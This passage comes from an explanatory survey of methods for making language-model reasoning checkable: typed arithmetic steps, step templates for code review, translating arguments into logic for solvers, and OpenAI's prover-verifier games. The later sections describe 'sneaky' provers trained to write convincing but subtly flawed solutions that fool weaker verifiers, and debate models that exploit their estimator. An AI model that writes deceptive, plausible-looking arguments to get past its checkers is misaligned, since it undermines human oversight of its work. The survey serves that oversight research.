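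The gain in correct answers was much smaller for models that were already strong. LogicAgent and Graph of Verification, which call a model repeatedly to check their own work, answered slightly more ProverQA problems correctly with Qwen3-8B than PROOF-R1 did, but generated roughly eight to ten times as much text. PROOF-R1 had a larger share of steps that fitted their rules than a reconstruction of PRoSFI did. The results are not comparable with those Chen and colleagues published, because Zhang and colleagues used a form of training that needs less compute and included a third answer option, "uncertain".

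The model's skill at writing steps carried over partly to FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people. On 51 of these problems, the share of Qwen3-8B's steps that correctly followed the rule they named rose from 38.9% to 59.7%, after the researchers added seven families of rules that the training problems had not needed. The share of correct answers rose only from 88.9% to 90.9%.

### Types and units for arithmetic

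Both training methods start from premises already written as formulas, but school word problems are written only in English, and most of the steps in solving them are calculations. In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) designed a language for writing these steps that uses *types*, which in programming specify what kind of value something is. The idea comes from the Curry–Howard correspondence between proofs and programs. A proof of "if A then B" corresponds to a program that turns evidence for A into evidence for B, so checking the program's types also checks the proof.

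Perrier uses simple types for whole numbers, integers and fractions, with units such as "count" and "usd". GPT-5 writes each step under a heading such as Extract-Number, Compute-Add or Therefore, and a program checks that each operation has suitable inputs. For example, a step may add dollars to dollars but not dollars to a count. The program also builds a graph of the steps and looks for a path from the numbers in the problem to the answer.

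These types carry much less information than the propositions in a real proof. A well-typed step shows that its result is a number in an acceptable unit, not that it is the number the problem asked for. In the boxed-pencils error, 36, 4 and 9 are all counts, so the step passes the type check.

An argument can also pass with faulty steps. The relaxed standard requires a path to the answer and valid inputs for at least 30% of the steps. The strict standard raises that threshold to 80%, requires consistent units in at least 80% of the operations, and adds a check that the numbers agree. The program takes a majority vote among the arguments that pass and gives no answer if none pass.

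Perrier tested this on 199 GSM8K questions, with three attempts at each. At least one attempt passed the relaxed standard on 70.4% of questions and the strict one on 56.3%. Accuracy over all the questions was 69.8% under the relaxed standard and 54.3% under the strict one. This means that 139 of the 140 answers that passed the relaxed standard were correct, so passing is a good sign that an answer is right.

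The headline comparison is less informative because much of the apparent gain may come simply from writing out the steps. The baseline, in which GPT-5 gave only an answer, scored 19.6%, but even the attempts that failed the relaxed standard were right 40.9% of the time. The published totals also count 1,200 attempts, about twice as many as three per question would give, so the figures for individual attempts are hard to interpret.

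The unit check can also reject good arguments. In one of Perrier's worked examples, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the task is to find the total. The argument correctly gives $940, but it labels the 60 as a count instead of dollars. Subtracting a count from dollars is invalid, so half of the operations fail the unit check and the strict standard rejects the argument.

The verifier also relies partly on a language model. The program uses text patterns to decide which rule each line belongs to, and Perrier has GPT-5 classify the lines that the patterns can't handle. A mislabelled line would be checked against the wrong rule. Early versions of the classifier often mislabelled lines, and adding patterns that forced certain labels raised the scores for valid inputs and complete paths, so these scores depend on the labelling as well as on the arguments.

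### Dividing the checks between a program and a model

Other problems mix calculation with informal reasoning. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of step for these. A *compute* step contains an expression that a program can run. An *assume* step takes something from the problem as given. A *deduce* step draws an inference under a named pattern, such as modus ponens or transitivity, and a *conclude* step gives the answer. The prover writes in ordinary language, and a language model then translates the argument into these steps.

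The program runs the calculations, confirms that each step cites only earlier ones, and tests any rule of the problem that is written as an expression. In a robot-planning task, for example, it can check after every move that the robot is not on a forbidden square. A second language model, the auditor, judges everything else, including assumptions, deductions, rules stated only in words, and whether the final answer follows. When a check fails, the prover receives the error and tries again, up to five times.

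The share of checks the program can handle depends on the subject. In competition mathematics, it handled 80.7% of the checks on computations but only 10.8% of the checks on the problem's own rules. On CLUTRR, a set of stories from which the prover must work out how people are related, it handled 2.8% and 0.8% of them, respectively. Deductions always go to the auditor. The list of patterns includes "direct deduction" for inferences that don't fit the others, so naming a pattern may not narrow what the auditor has to judge.

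Zhong and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking as prover, translator and auditor. Accuracy rose from 83.3% to 90.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, a gain of two problems. It rose from 60.3% to 89.3% on robot planning and from 36.0% to 70.0% on CLUTRR. A simpler method, which prompts the model with its own questions about its draft, reached 70.3% on CLUTRR, so the step language gave no advantage over that method on a task where the program had almost nothing to check.

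When the researchers also replaced the program's checks on calculations and rules with more auditing by the language model, the AIME score fell back to 83.3%. Success on the largest planning problems fell from 82% to 77%, though on the smallest it rose from 98% to 99%. The differences are small, but the program's checks did better in most comparisons. In planning, they did better only on the longer tasks.

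In a separate test on GSM8K solutions with known errors, the complete verifier wrongly accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and wrongly rejected 11.4% of the good ones. Accepting that many flawed solutions is a serious weakness for a verifier on problems this easy.

### A list of possible faults

For the part of an argument that a program checks, the designer can write down every way a step can fail. In PROOF-R1, the list is short:

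- The step lacks a required field, reuses an identifier, or contains a formula that the program can't read.
- It cites something that is neither a premise nor an accepted conclusion.
- Its conclusion doesn't follow from what it cites, or the solver can't tell.
- The conclusion follows, but not by the named rule.
- It repeats an earlier conclusion, restates something it cites, or says something true in every situation.
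- It is the final step and doesn't match the chosen answer.

Like the list of faults in NDL proofs, this list of faults needs no "Others" category. It has to include the solver's failure to decide, because Church and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether every first-order formula is valid. In practice, short steps keep the questions easy for the solver.

Zhang and colleagues collected 6,129 responses from three versions of Qwen2.5, and 5,844 of these, or 95%, contained a list of steps that the program could read. The lists held 31,588 steps. The solver found that 18,734 of them followed from what they cited and 12,200 did not. Of the remaining 654 steps, 525 had unreadable formulas, 128 cited something missing, and one reused an identifier. A second solver agreed with the first on all 30,934 steps it checked.

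When every step that the answer depends on passes, the answer follows from the premises. The first such step cites only premises, so its conclusion follows from them. Each later step cites premises or conclusions that already follow from the premises, so its conclusion does too. This assumes that the solver and the program that reads the formulas work correctly, and that the formulas mean what the English says. The premises must also be consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction.

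A language model can be nearly as accurate as a solver on steps this small. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a sample of 2,000 steps without showing it the solver's verdicts. It judged valid all 1,185 steps that the solver had accepted, and it judged invalid 767 of the 772 that the solver had rejected. But no prover in this test had trained against GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't show how accurate the model would be against a prover rewarded for getting bad steps past it.

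## The case for ordinary language in a fixed template

Formal steps need premises that can be written as formulas. That works for logic puzzles and parts of school mathematics, but people also ask language models whether a change to a program is safe, whether a tax rule covers a certain worker, or what a set of medical abstracts shows. To prove something about an ordinary program, a prover would first need a formal account of the programming language and every framework the program uses. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) consider this impractical for large codebases that mix languages and frameworks.

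Their alternative is a *semi-formal* argument, written in ordinary language in a fixed template. Requiring the prover to show its evidence is meant to make it look for that evidence before answering, and to let a reader see which evidence is supposed to support which claim.

### A template for comparing two patches

A *patch* is a set of changes to a program's source code. Ugare and Chandra, who work at Meta, mainly studied whether two patches for the same bug behave alike. No program can decide this in general, so they used a narrower definition, under which two patches are equivalent if every test in the project's test suite gives the same result with both. Running the tests therefore gives the correct answer for each pair. The model could search and read the project's files and run small scripts to see how Python behaves, but it could not run the project's code.

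In condensed form, the template has these parts:

- Definition: what it means for two patches to be equivalent
- Premises: what each patch changes, and what the tests check
- Analysis: for each test, a claim that it will pass or fail with the first patch and another for the second, each with a trace of what the code does
- Counterexample: a test whose result differs, or a reason why there is no such test
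- Conclusion: equivalent or not, according to the definition

One of the test cases comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A function has to write the year as two digits, so that 476 becomes "76". The first patch calls a function named "format" to pad the year to four digits, then takes the last two. The second patch takes the remainder after dividing by 100. Without the template, the model concluded that both give "76" and that the patches are equivalent.

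Without the template, the model treated "format" as Python's built-in function. But the same file defines its own "format" at line 340, which Python uses instead. That function takes a date and fails when given the number 476, because a number has no day. With the template, the model looked up the definition and correctly answered that a test would fail with the first patch and pass with the second. A reader can check the decisive claim by opening the file at line 340, whereas the free-form answer made no claim about where "format" came from. However, the model's templated answer has headings for function definitions and framework behaviour that are missing from the published template, so it is hard to tell how much the template's slots prompted the search.

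Ugare and Chandra wrote similar templates for other tasks. In the template for locating bugs, the model writes premises about what a failing test requires, then makes claims about where the code departs from them. It must cite a premise and a line of code for each claim, and a claim for each guess about the bug's location. These citations serve the same purpose as the line numbers in the pencil argument. In one case, a program crashed because a function kept calling itself. The model identified the crashing function as the source of the bug when it worked without the template, but traced the fault to an earlier line that had stored the wrong value when it used the template.

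### Accuracy with and without the template

Ugare and Chandra tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same tasks with and without the template. The 170 pairs of patches in the first row are deliberately hard, and they tested only Opus on them. In many of the pairs, the two patches look alike but only one passes the tests. A step is one round in which the model searches, reads or runs something.

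| Task | Model | Right without template | Right with template | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 hard pairs of patches | Opus | 78.2% | 88.8% | 10.08 → 28.17 |
| 200 patches compared with a known fix | Opus | 87.0% | 93.0% | 19.7 → 37.82 |
| 200 patches compared with a known fix | Sonnet | 84.5% | 91.5% | 20.67 → 43.23 |
| 15 questions about code | Opus | 78.3% | 87.0% | 10.8 → 19.7 |
| 15 questions about code | Sonnet | 84.2% | 84.8% | 17.6 → 25.3 |
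| 90 bugs, located at the first guess | Opus | 30.0% | 34.4% | Not reported |
| 90 bugs, located at the first guess | Sonnet | 20.0% | 16.7% | Not reported |

On the hard pairs, the template improved completeness much more than soundness. With it, Opus recognized 93.0% of the equivalent pairs, up from 78.0%, and 82.9% of the pairs that differed, up from 78.6%. These percentages fit a split of 100 equivalent pairs and 70 different ones, in which case false rejections fell from 22 to 7 and false acceptances from 15 to 12.

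With the template, Opus also took 2.8 times as many steps on the hard pairs. The experiment did not include a model that searched for just as long and then wrote freely, so the higher score could come from the structure, the extra searching or both.

Two other results suggest that longer searching doesn't explain everything. Searching without the template didn't help Opus on the 200 patches. It scored 87.0% after about 20 steps, and 87.5% when it got the modified files up front and answered in a single call. In a smaller test of bug finding, where Opus got all the code up front and again answered in one call, the template raised the share of bugs found within five guesses from 55.6% to 63.9%. But those percentages fit a total of 36 bugs, which makes the difference three bugs. A model that fills in a template also writes out more of its reasoning, which may help by itself.

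Sonnet gained seven points on the patches and nothing on the other tasks. Its change on the code questions is too small to mean anything, since there were only 15 questions and two other language models graded the answers. With the template, Sonnet located 15 bugs at its first guess instead of 18, and its score for five guesses fell slightly, from 31.1% to 30.0%. Ugare and Chandra suggest that the benefit may level off when a model is already good at a task. That could explain the code questions, where Sonnet started ahead of Opus, but not the bugs, where it started well behind. Their conclusion that the template helps consistently on all three tasks holds for Opus but not for Sonnet.

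### Slots without the evidence they call for

The template is only part of the prompt. No program rejects an answer that skips a trace or leaves it vague, so it is closer to a request than to an output format in the strict sense. Ugare and Chandra write that the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but their own analysis of Opus's errors on the 200 patches shows that it can. They found three main kinds:

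- Opus assumed what a function does without fully tracing it, although the template told it to.
- It guessed from a function's name how an outside library behaves, because it didn't have the library's source code.
- It noticed a real difference between two patches and wrongly decided that the difference would not affect the tests.

A careful reader might catch the first two by asking for the missing trace. The third is harder because the evidence is there and the mistake is in judging how much it matters.

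An argument can also mislead when all the evidence it lists is accurate. One code question asked whether a program needs a certain check for a missing directory. Using the template, Opus traced five functions, found a real situation in which the directory could be missing, and concluded that the check was necessary. It missed that a later part of the program already handles this situation. The answer scored 57% against the experts' marking scheme, and Ugare and Chandra use it to warn that deeper reasoning can lead to "more confident wrong answers". A reader who looked up all five functions would find nothing wrong with them, because a template can only make a prover list the evidence it found.

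Ugare and Chandra scored only the final answers, because judging each step would have required experts. They acknowledge that a model may reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They also didn't test whether a person or a weaker model catches more errors in a completed template than in free prose. They designed the templates to be easier to check by hand than a full record of the agent's actions, and concede that a completed template lacks the automatic checks of a formal proof. Their experiments therefore show that a template can make a prover more accurate, but not that it makes the prover's mistakes easier to catch.

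### Translating the steps into logic

One way to add an automatic check is to let the prover write in ordinary language and have a second model translate each step into logic for a solver. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, built a system that does this for reasoning about law, medicine and everyday facts. It needs no template from the prover, because a language model first splits the prover's argument into steps. The system then takes the steps in order:

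1. A language model translates the step into a formula. It reuses the terms from earlier steps where it can and adds new ones if it must. If repeated attempts fail, the step is *untranslatable*.
2. The solver checks whether the formula conflicts with what the system has already established. If it does, the step is a *contradiction*.
3. The solver checks whether the formula follows from what the system has established. If it does, the step passes.
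4. If the formula neither conflicts nor follows, a language model looks for missing premises in the question, in the supplied documents and in common sense, and translates those too. The solver discards any that conflict with earlier statements and tests the step again. If the step still doesn't follow, it is *ungrounded*.

In the published example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. According to a document, children qualify if they are under 21 and live with a parent.

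| Step | Formula | Premise the system adds | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(Charlie) = 2005, LivesWith(Charlie, Bob) and Parent(Bob, Charlie) | The same formula | The question |
| He is at most 18 in 2023 | age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | For every person x and year y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) | Common sense |
| Children of 18 or under who live with a parent qualify | For every x, if age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 and x lives with a parent, then Qualifies(x) | The same rule with "< 21" in place of "≤ 18" | The document |
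| Charlie qualifies | Qualifies(Charlie) | None | |

The second step follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third follows because everyone who is 18 or under is also under 21. The fourth needs no new premise, since the first two steps show that Charlie meets the conditions in the third.

The verdict depends on which premises the translator writes. Feng and colleagues say that if the second step had claimed that Charlie is at most 15, the system would report a contradiction. But their premise only sets an upper limit on his age. If Charlie were 10, both the premise and the false claim would be true, so the solver would find no contradiction and the step would be labeled ungrounded unless the translator also added a lower limit. Either label would stop the step, but "ungrounded" would give the prover the wrong explanation of its error.

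The method can catch mistakes that are easy to overlook in prose. In an argument about drug delivery, the prover wrote that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules with a mass of up to 1,000 daltons. Two steps later, it concluded that large therapeutic molecules could pass through these channels. The system added the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver reported a contradiction.

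Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to write and translate arguments on three sets of problems: ProofWriter (artificial facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA (tax law). The next table gives the results, with the figures for failed arguments derived from the published ones.

| Problems | Arguments that passed | Right answers overall | Right answers when the argument passed | Right answers when it failed |
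|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | about 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | about 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | about 79% |

Passing the check is strong evidence that an answer is right on ProofWriter but almost none on BioASQ, where the system rejected three quarters of the arguments, most of which had right answers. Some of those arguments were flawed, so not all the rejections were mistakes. Still, the check was least informative on subjects where few people would attempt a formal proof, and those are the subjects semi-formal methods are meant for.

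The solver also cannot check whether a premise is true. The first step about Charlie passes because the system adds the step itself as a premise, which is harmless only if the question contains that information. Feng and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the premises. On SARA, the model judged that 93.5% of the premises attributed to the text were in it, but it accepted only 83.9% of the common-sense ones. They say that the system cannot guarantee that the premises or the original argument are correct, since a language model may mistranslate a step or supply a bad premise.

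When the prover used feedback on which steps had failed to revise its arguments, the share that passed rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. The share of right answers changed by less than two percentage points on each. A revision can help an argument pass without making it better. In a question about whether a tax rule covered a farm worker, the prover had written that there "might be jurisdictional implications". The translator could not translate this step because it had no way to express a possibility. The prover deleted the step, and the argument passed. The caveat did not affect the answer here, but in other cases a reader would want to keep one like it.

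Passing arguments were more useful as training data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model Chen and colleagues used for PRoSFI, answered 51.1% of ProofWriter problems correctly after training on passing arguments and 47.3% after training on randomly chosen ones.

### Checking each step as the model writes

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a template with step-by-step translation. Its prover fills in three slots for each step: the premises it uses, an explanation that supplies background knowledge (such as "a father is a parent"), and the fact it derives. The prover has to include its background assumptions in the step, whereas Feng and colleagues' system looks for them afterwards. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translates each step, and a solver checks it before the prover moves on to the next.

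Each step receives the score

S = λF + (1 − λ)V

F is 1 if the premises and explanation are consistent and acceptable given the problem, and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the derived fact follows, 0 if the solver refutes it or can't parse the formula, and between 0 and 1 if the solver can't decide. The weight λ sets the balance between F and V. A step needs a score of at least 0.8, and the average so far must be at least 0.5. If a step fails, the prover receives the reason and tries again from that point. After two failed attempts, the system accepts the better one and moves on, so a finished argument can still contain steps that failed.

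Hu and colleagues tested seven models, most of them small, on eight sets of problems. The models used the same three-slot template with and without the checks, so the experiment measures the effect of checking and retrying, not of the template. With the template alone, GPT-4o-mini answered 70.7% of the problems correctly, but only 21.5% of its responses were both correct and verified at every step. With the checks, these figures rose to 78.5% and 46.6%. Averaged over the seven models, the first figure rose by about 3 percentage points and the second by about 17.

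The larger gain is less impressive than it looks, because the same kind of check both guides the prover and measures the result. A prover that retries whenever a step fails will end up with more steps that pass. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether an explanation fits the problem, and is told to be lenient and object only to clear conflicts.

Some results got worse. On LogiQA, a set of reading problems that test logic, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 54.5%. On SARA, the share of steps that failed the check rose from 55.0% to 68.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model.

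Hu and colleagues also used SARA to test the two parts of the score separately. GPT-4o-mini originally answered 60.3% of the questions correctly. Retrying based on F alone, which relies largely on a language model's judgment, raised this to 71.0%. Using V alone, which relies on the solver, raised it to 73.2%, as did using both. The solver made a much bigger difference to the steps, of which 37.2% failed the check with F alone and 15.8% with V alone. So for someone who wants only the right answer, a language model's objections gave most of the improvement that the solver did.

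As with Ugare and Chandra's template, the models did not always fill in the slots as instructed. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave bare answers with no steps. Hu and colleagues later trained the same model on examples of corrected reasoning. In one published answer from the trained model, the first step lists all 18 premises of the problem, though it needs only five. This doesn't affect the solver, but a reader can no longer tell which premises matter, and so can't check the step locally. The format that Chen and colleagues designed avoids this by limiting each step to fewer than five dependencies.

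### Checking claims about code

Arguments can also be translated into a language more specialized than general-purpose logic. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave the translator a short vocabulary for describing code. Its statements record, for example, that a line defines a variable, that a value flows from one variable to another, or that a line runs only under a certain condition. A program then applies fixed rules to these statements to check whether they support the agent's answer.

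For an answer to be right, the statements must be true of the code, and the answer must follow from them. Sistla and colleagues checked only the second condition and left the first to future work. Their system doesn't compare the translator's report of what a line of code does with the line itself, so it can miss errors in the report.

The first test of the method used 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. An agent explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations to be valid. The checking program looks for a variable without a value, a place that uses it, and a flow of data connecting the two. It confirmed only 18 of the 88 valid explanations and none of the invalid ones. Many valid explanations failed because the translator left out facts they contained. Running the translator five times and pooling its statements raised the number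 confirmed to 36, and at least one explanation passed for 13 of the 20 bugs.

The formal check only searches for a connection. An extra statement can help complete a connection but never break one, so adding a false statement through pooling makes acceptance more likely. Sistla and colleagues nevertheless consider pooling safe in practice, because they see it as only adding missing facts and expect the check to catch any inconsistencies.

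The second test had 20 questions about whether two pieces of code are equivalent, most of them from real code reviews. In this test, the translator worked from the code that the agent retrieved, and the program did not use the agent's prose explanation, so it provided a second way to reach the answer rather than a check of the agent's argument. The agent got eight questions wrong, and the program caught six of those errors. Of the agent's 12 right answers, the program confirmed nine and wrongly rejected three.

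In one of the six, the two versions of a program used different functions to test whether a message was empty. The agent assumed from the names, "has_value" and "IsEmpty", that one was the opposite of the other. The checking program treats functions with different names as different, so it correctly classified the versions as not equivalent. The agent repeated its mistake even when it could see the definitions of both functions.

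The same caution explains the program's own mistakes. It rejected a harmless rewriting of one kind of branching statement as another because the vocabulary could not express that the two do the same thing. All six errors it caught were false claims by the agent that two pieces of code were equivalent. A program that always answered "not equivalent" would also have caught those six, and would have been right on 12 of the 20 questions, compared with 15 for the real one. The real program scored higher because it accepted three of the eight equivalent pairs and none of the pairs that were not equivalent.

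## The case for training against a verifier and leaving the format free

In all the approaches so far, somebody decides in advance what an argument must look like. Researchers can instead reward a prover for arguments that a weaker model, the verifier, judges correctly, and leave the format free. Kirchner and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school word problems. They "do not enforce any output structure", and their reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and on the verifier's score for how convincing the solution was. The trained prover still wrote tidy solutions that work out one quantity at a time.

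Kirchner and colleagues did give the prover some guidance, first training it lightly on human-written mathematics and then prompting it to explain every step and put the answer on a separate line. When they repeated the experiment without the training on human-written mathematics, the game developed in much the same way. But any large language model's pretraining data includes many worked solutions, so the experiment shows that a prover can keep and refine a familiar layout, not that it would invent one.

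### Helpful and sneaky provers

The prover and the verifier both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prompt assigned the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role, it had to write correct solutions that the verifier would find convincing. In the sneaky role, it had to write convincing solutions with a subtle flaw that changed the answer. A program compared each final answer with the known correct answer.

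Each round of *checkability training*, as Kirchner and colleagues call the method, has two phases:

1. A new verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each.
2. A new prover learns by reinforcement to earn high rewards from this verifier. It practises on a separate half of the problems.

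Both models start each round from their original weights, so only the verifier's collection of examples carries over. A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes a training example in the next, and the sneaky prover then has to find another.

The most successful version of the reward compares each solution's score with the average for the prover's other attempts at the same problem. A below-average solution gets −1, whatever its answer. An above-average solution gains its margin over the average if its answer suits the role, and loses that margin if it does not. Suppose the prover wrote the same four solutions to the pencil problem in each role:

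| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, with a quarter of the boxed pencils | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right but muddled | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and obviously so | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover scores lower for a muddled right answer than for a plausible wrong one. This scoring strongly pushes the prover to be convincing, and it departs from the theory behind the game.

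### What the theorem assumes

In the theoretical version, the verifier v gives each solution a score between 0 and 1. Let q be 1 if the solution's answer suits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward r(v, q) must meet two conditions:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂, so an answer that suits the role always earns more than one that does not.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among answers that suit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

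The verifier moves first, and the prover then chooses its best response in each role. The order matters because Anil and colleagues had shown that other versions of the game can settle into undesirable outcomes. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is a stable outcome of a game in which one player commits first. Kirchner and colleagues proved that completeness and soundness hold at any Stackelberg equilibrium of their game, and that any verifier and helpful prover with both properties are part of such an equilibrium.

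Soundness can be proved by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the verifier makes no errors on the solutions it receives, but would give some wrong solution a score above 0. The sneaky prover can't already be submitting that solution, because the verifier would then be making an error. But the prover could get a higher reward by switching to it, so it isn't playing its best response, and this isn't an equilibrium.

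This proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, so it can produce any convincing wrong solution. A real prover finds only some of the verifier's weaknesses. The proof also assumes that an error-free verifier exists. Kim and Lee, whose later theorem has a similar proof, explicitly assume such a verifier and call it a perfect classifier. But it wouldn't need the prover's help. Since "correct" here means only that the final answer is right, the verifier could use a stored list of answers and ignore the arguments. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect clear writing. If training does produce clear writing, it is probably because the verifier is too weak to judge anything else.

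Kirchner and colleagues don't claim that training will reach an equilibrium, and their practical definition of soundness covers only adversarial provers from the same model family as the helpful one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), which develops the theory of such games, says that the protocol has important theoretical limitations.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested a related game, a form of debate in which a prover splits a claim into smaller ones, an estimator gives each a probability, and the prover picks one to examine further. Honest play should win in theory, but the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that carried no information. Guan and Hou attribute this failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training. Their models had only about a billion parameters,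 so lack of ability may also have contributed.

### Solutions that people can judge in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the same prover only to get right answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and many became unintelligible even though their answers were still right.

They then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each solution. After dropping four contractors who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgments. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions from the prover trained for correctness alone, especially on problems that prover could not solve reliably. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on solutions from less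 heavily trained models.

With checkability training, the helpful prover solved more problems in each round, and the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the last round, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's. The prover was therefore more accurate than the original model with no loss of *legibility*, which is how easily a person or a weaker model can tell whether an argument is correct.

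This was the most surprising result, because the prover had learned to write for a small language model, with no person involved in the training, and its solutions also suited hurried people. However, all the problems came from GSM8K or from an extension of it written by ChatGPT, where solutions follow a fairly standard pattern. The contractors also saw only problems for which the researchers could collect both right and wrong solutions, which excluded about a third of the problems in each round. And because of the 45-second limit, the study didn't test what a careful reader would find.

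The models were also from the older GPT-4 generation. Newer *reasoning models* write a long trace of working before they answer. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models. They cut each trace off at several points, asked small models to finish the problem from each point, and averaged the small models' accuracy. A trace that skips essential steps should be less useful to a small model.

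GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, ranked eleventh by this measure, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, third for accuracy, ranked first. More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, but the correlation was only −0.39. This gives some support to the idea that training for right answers makes reasoning harder for others to use, though the 12 models differ in many other ways. The measure also uses only traces that reached the right answer. Roytburg and colleagues found that it helped predict how well weak models could check reasoning in mathematics and logic, but it helped less with reasoning about facts.

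### Mistakes that fool the verifier

To test whether the verifiers had become harder to fool, Kirchner and colleagues used three rewards to train new provers that played only the sneaky role, and counted the training steps each needed to find a successful trick. The number generally rose from round to round. After the first round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. Verifiers a tenth of that size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues call these tests far from complete because they did not try attacks that use the verifier's internal workings, or many other known methods.

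The sneaky prover's mistakes changed as well. In early rounds, its solutions often had several obvious errors. When GPT-4 rated small portions of later solutions, it rated most as sound but at least one as still clearly bad. OpenAI gives two examples for a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45.

- In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly finds that Shawna is 9, then writes 5 × 9 = 36.
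- In round 3, it writes that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75.

A calculator would catch the first mistake but not the second, which uses the wrong relationship between Aliya and Shawna. Kirchner and colleagues describe one of the flaws they published as an incorrect translation of words into equations. Taking a quarter of the boxed pencils is the same kind of error.

Other late examples were less subtle. One solution from round 3 has to count the days from 1 November to 28 February. It gives November 11 days, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14, and later divides 70 by 75 to get 16.67. Another divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so two friends buy a gallon of paint too many. The verifier gave both solutions high scores, even after several rounds of adversarial training. Both contained GSM8K's special brackets, so a simple program could have found the arithmetic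 errors.

It is less clear whether the later mistakes were also harder for people to spot. In an early pilot study with only ten contractors, they became worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the study had design flaws.

### When the game breaks down

The results depended heavily on the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's training compute, training became unstable. One solution from this experiment opens with many sentences about defining "useful concepts" and ends by giving a person's age as 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds.

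Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the failures, but they suggest another reason for each. A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, while a prover the same size as its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. *Trust but Verify* also warns that a language model used as a verifier without further training becomes unreliable near the limit of its competence. Ideally, the verifier should be much weaker than the prover but still know the subject well enough to follow the argument, and the suitable range of verifier ability may shift as problems get harder.

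The choice of reward also mattered. When Kirchner and colleagues used a reward that matched their theorem more closely, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They think this happened because the two roles quickly developed different writing styles. Most helpful solutions are right and most sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier can do well in training by recognizing the style, without learning much about mathematics. Throughout this version of training, a very small model could tell which role had written a solution. With the more successful reward, it could do so in early rounds, but by the last round it did little better than guessing.

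A required format might reduce this problem, because two provers filling in the same short fields have fewer ways to differ in style. Kirchner and colleagues did not test this.

### The legibility tax

The prover trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. They took the idea from Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which defines a performance tax as the performance a model loses by being aligned. Kim and Lee report accuracies of about 60% for the checkable prover and 80% for the other, a tax of 20 percentage points. According to OpenAI, the checkable prover improved half as much as the other. If both reports are right, the original model solved about 40% of the problems.

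The 20-point gap in accuracy could vary with how the models are trained. Kirchner and colleagues say that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but easier to follow, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. They also noticed that the helpful prover got worse towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky one. And the prover had to find the answer and present it in the same text, whereas a person solving a hard problem usually makes rough notes first and writes a clean version afterwards.

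The prover could do the same, as Kirchner and colleagues suggested. One model would reason in whatever way works best, and another would turn the result into a proof. They thought this would also be safer, because training a model to make its reasoning look good might teach it to hide its intentions.

### A solver and a translator

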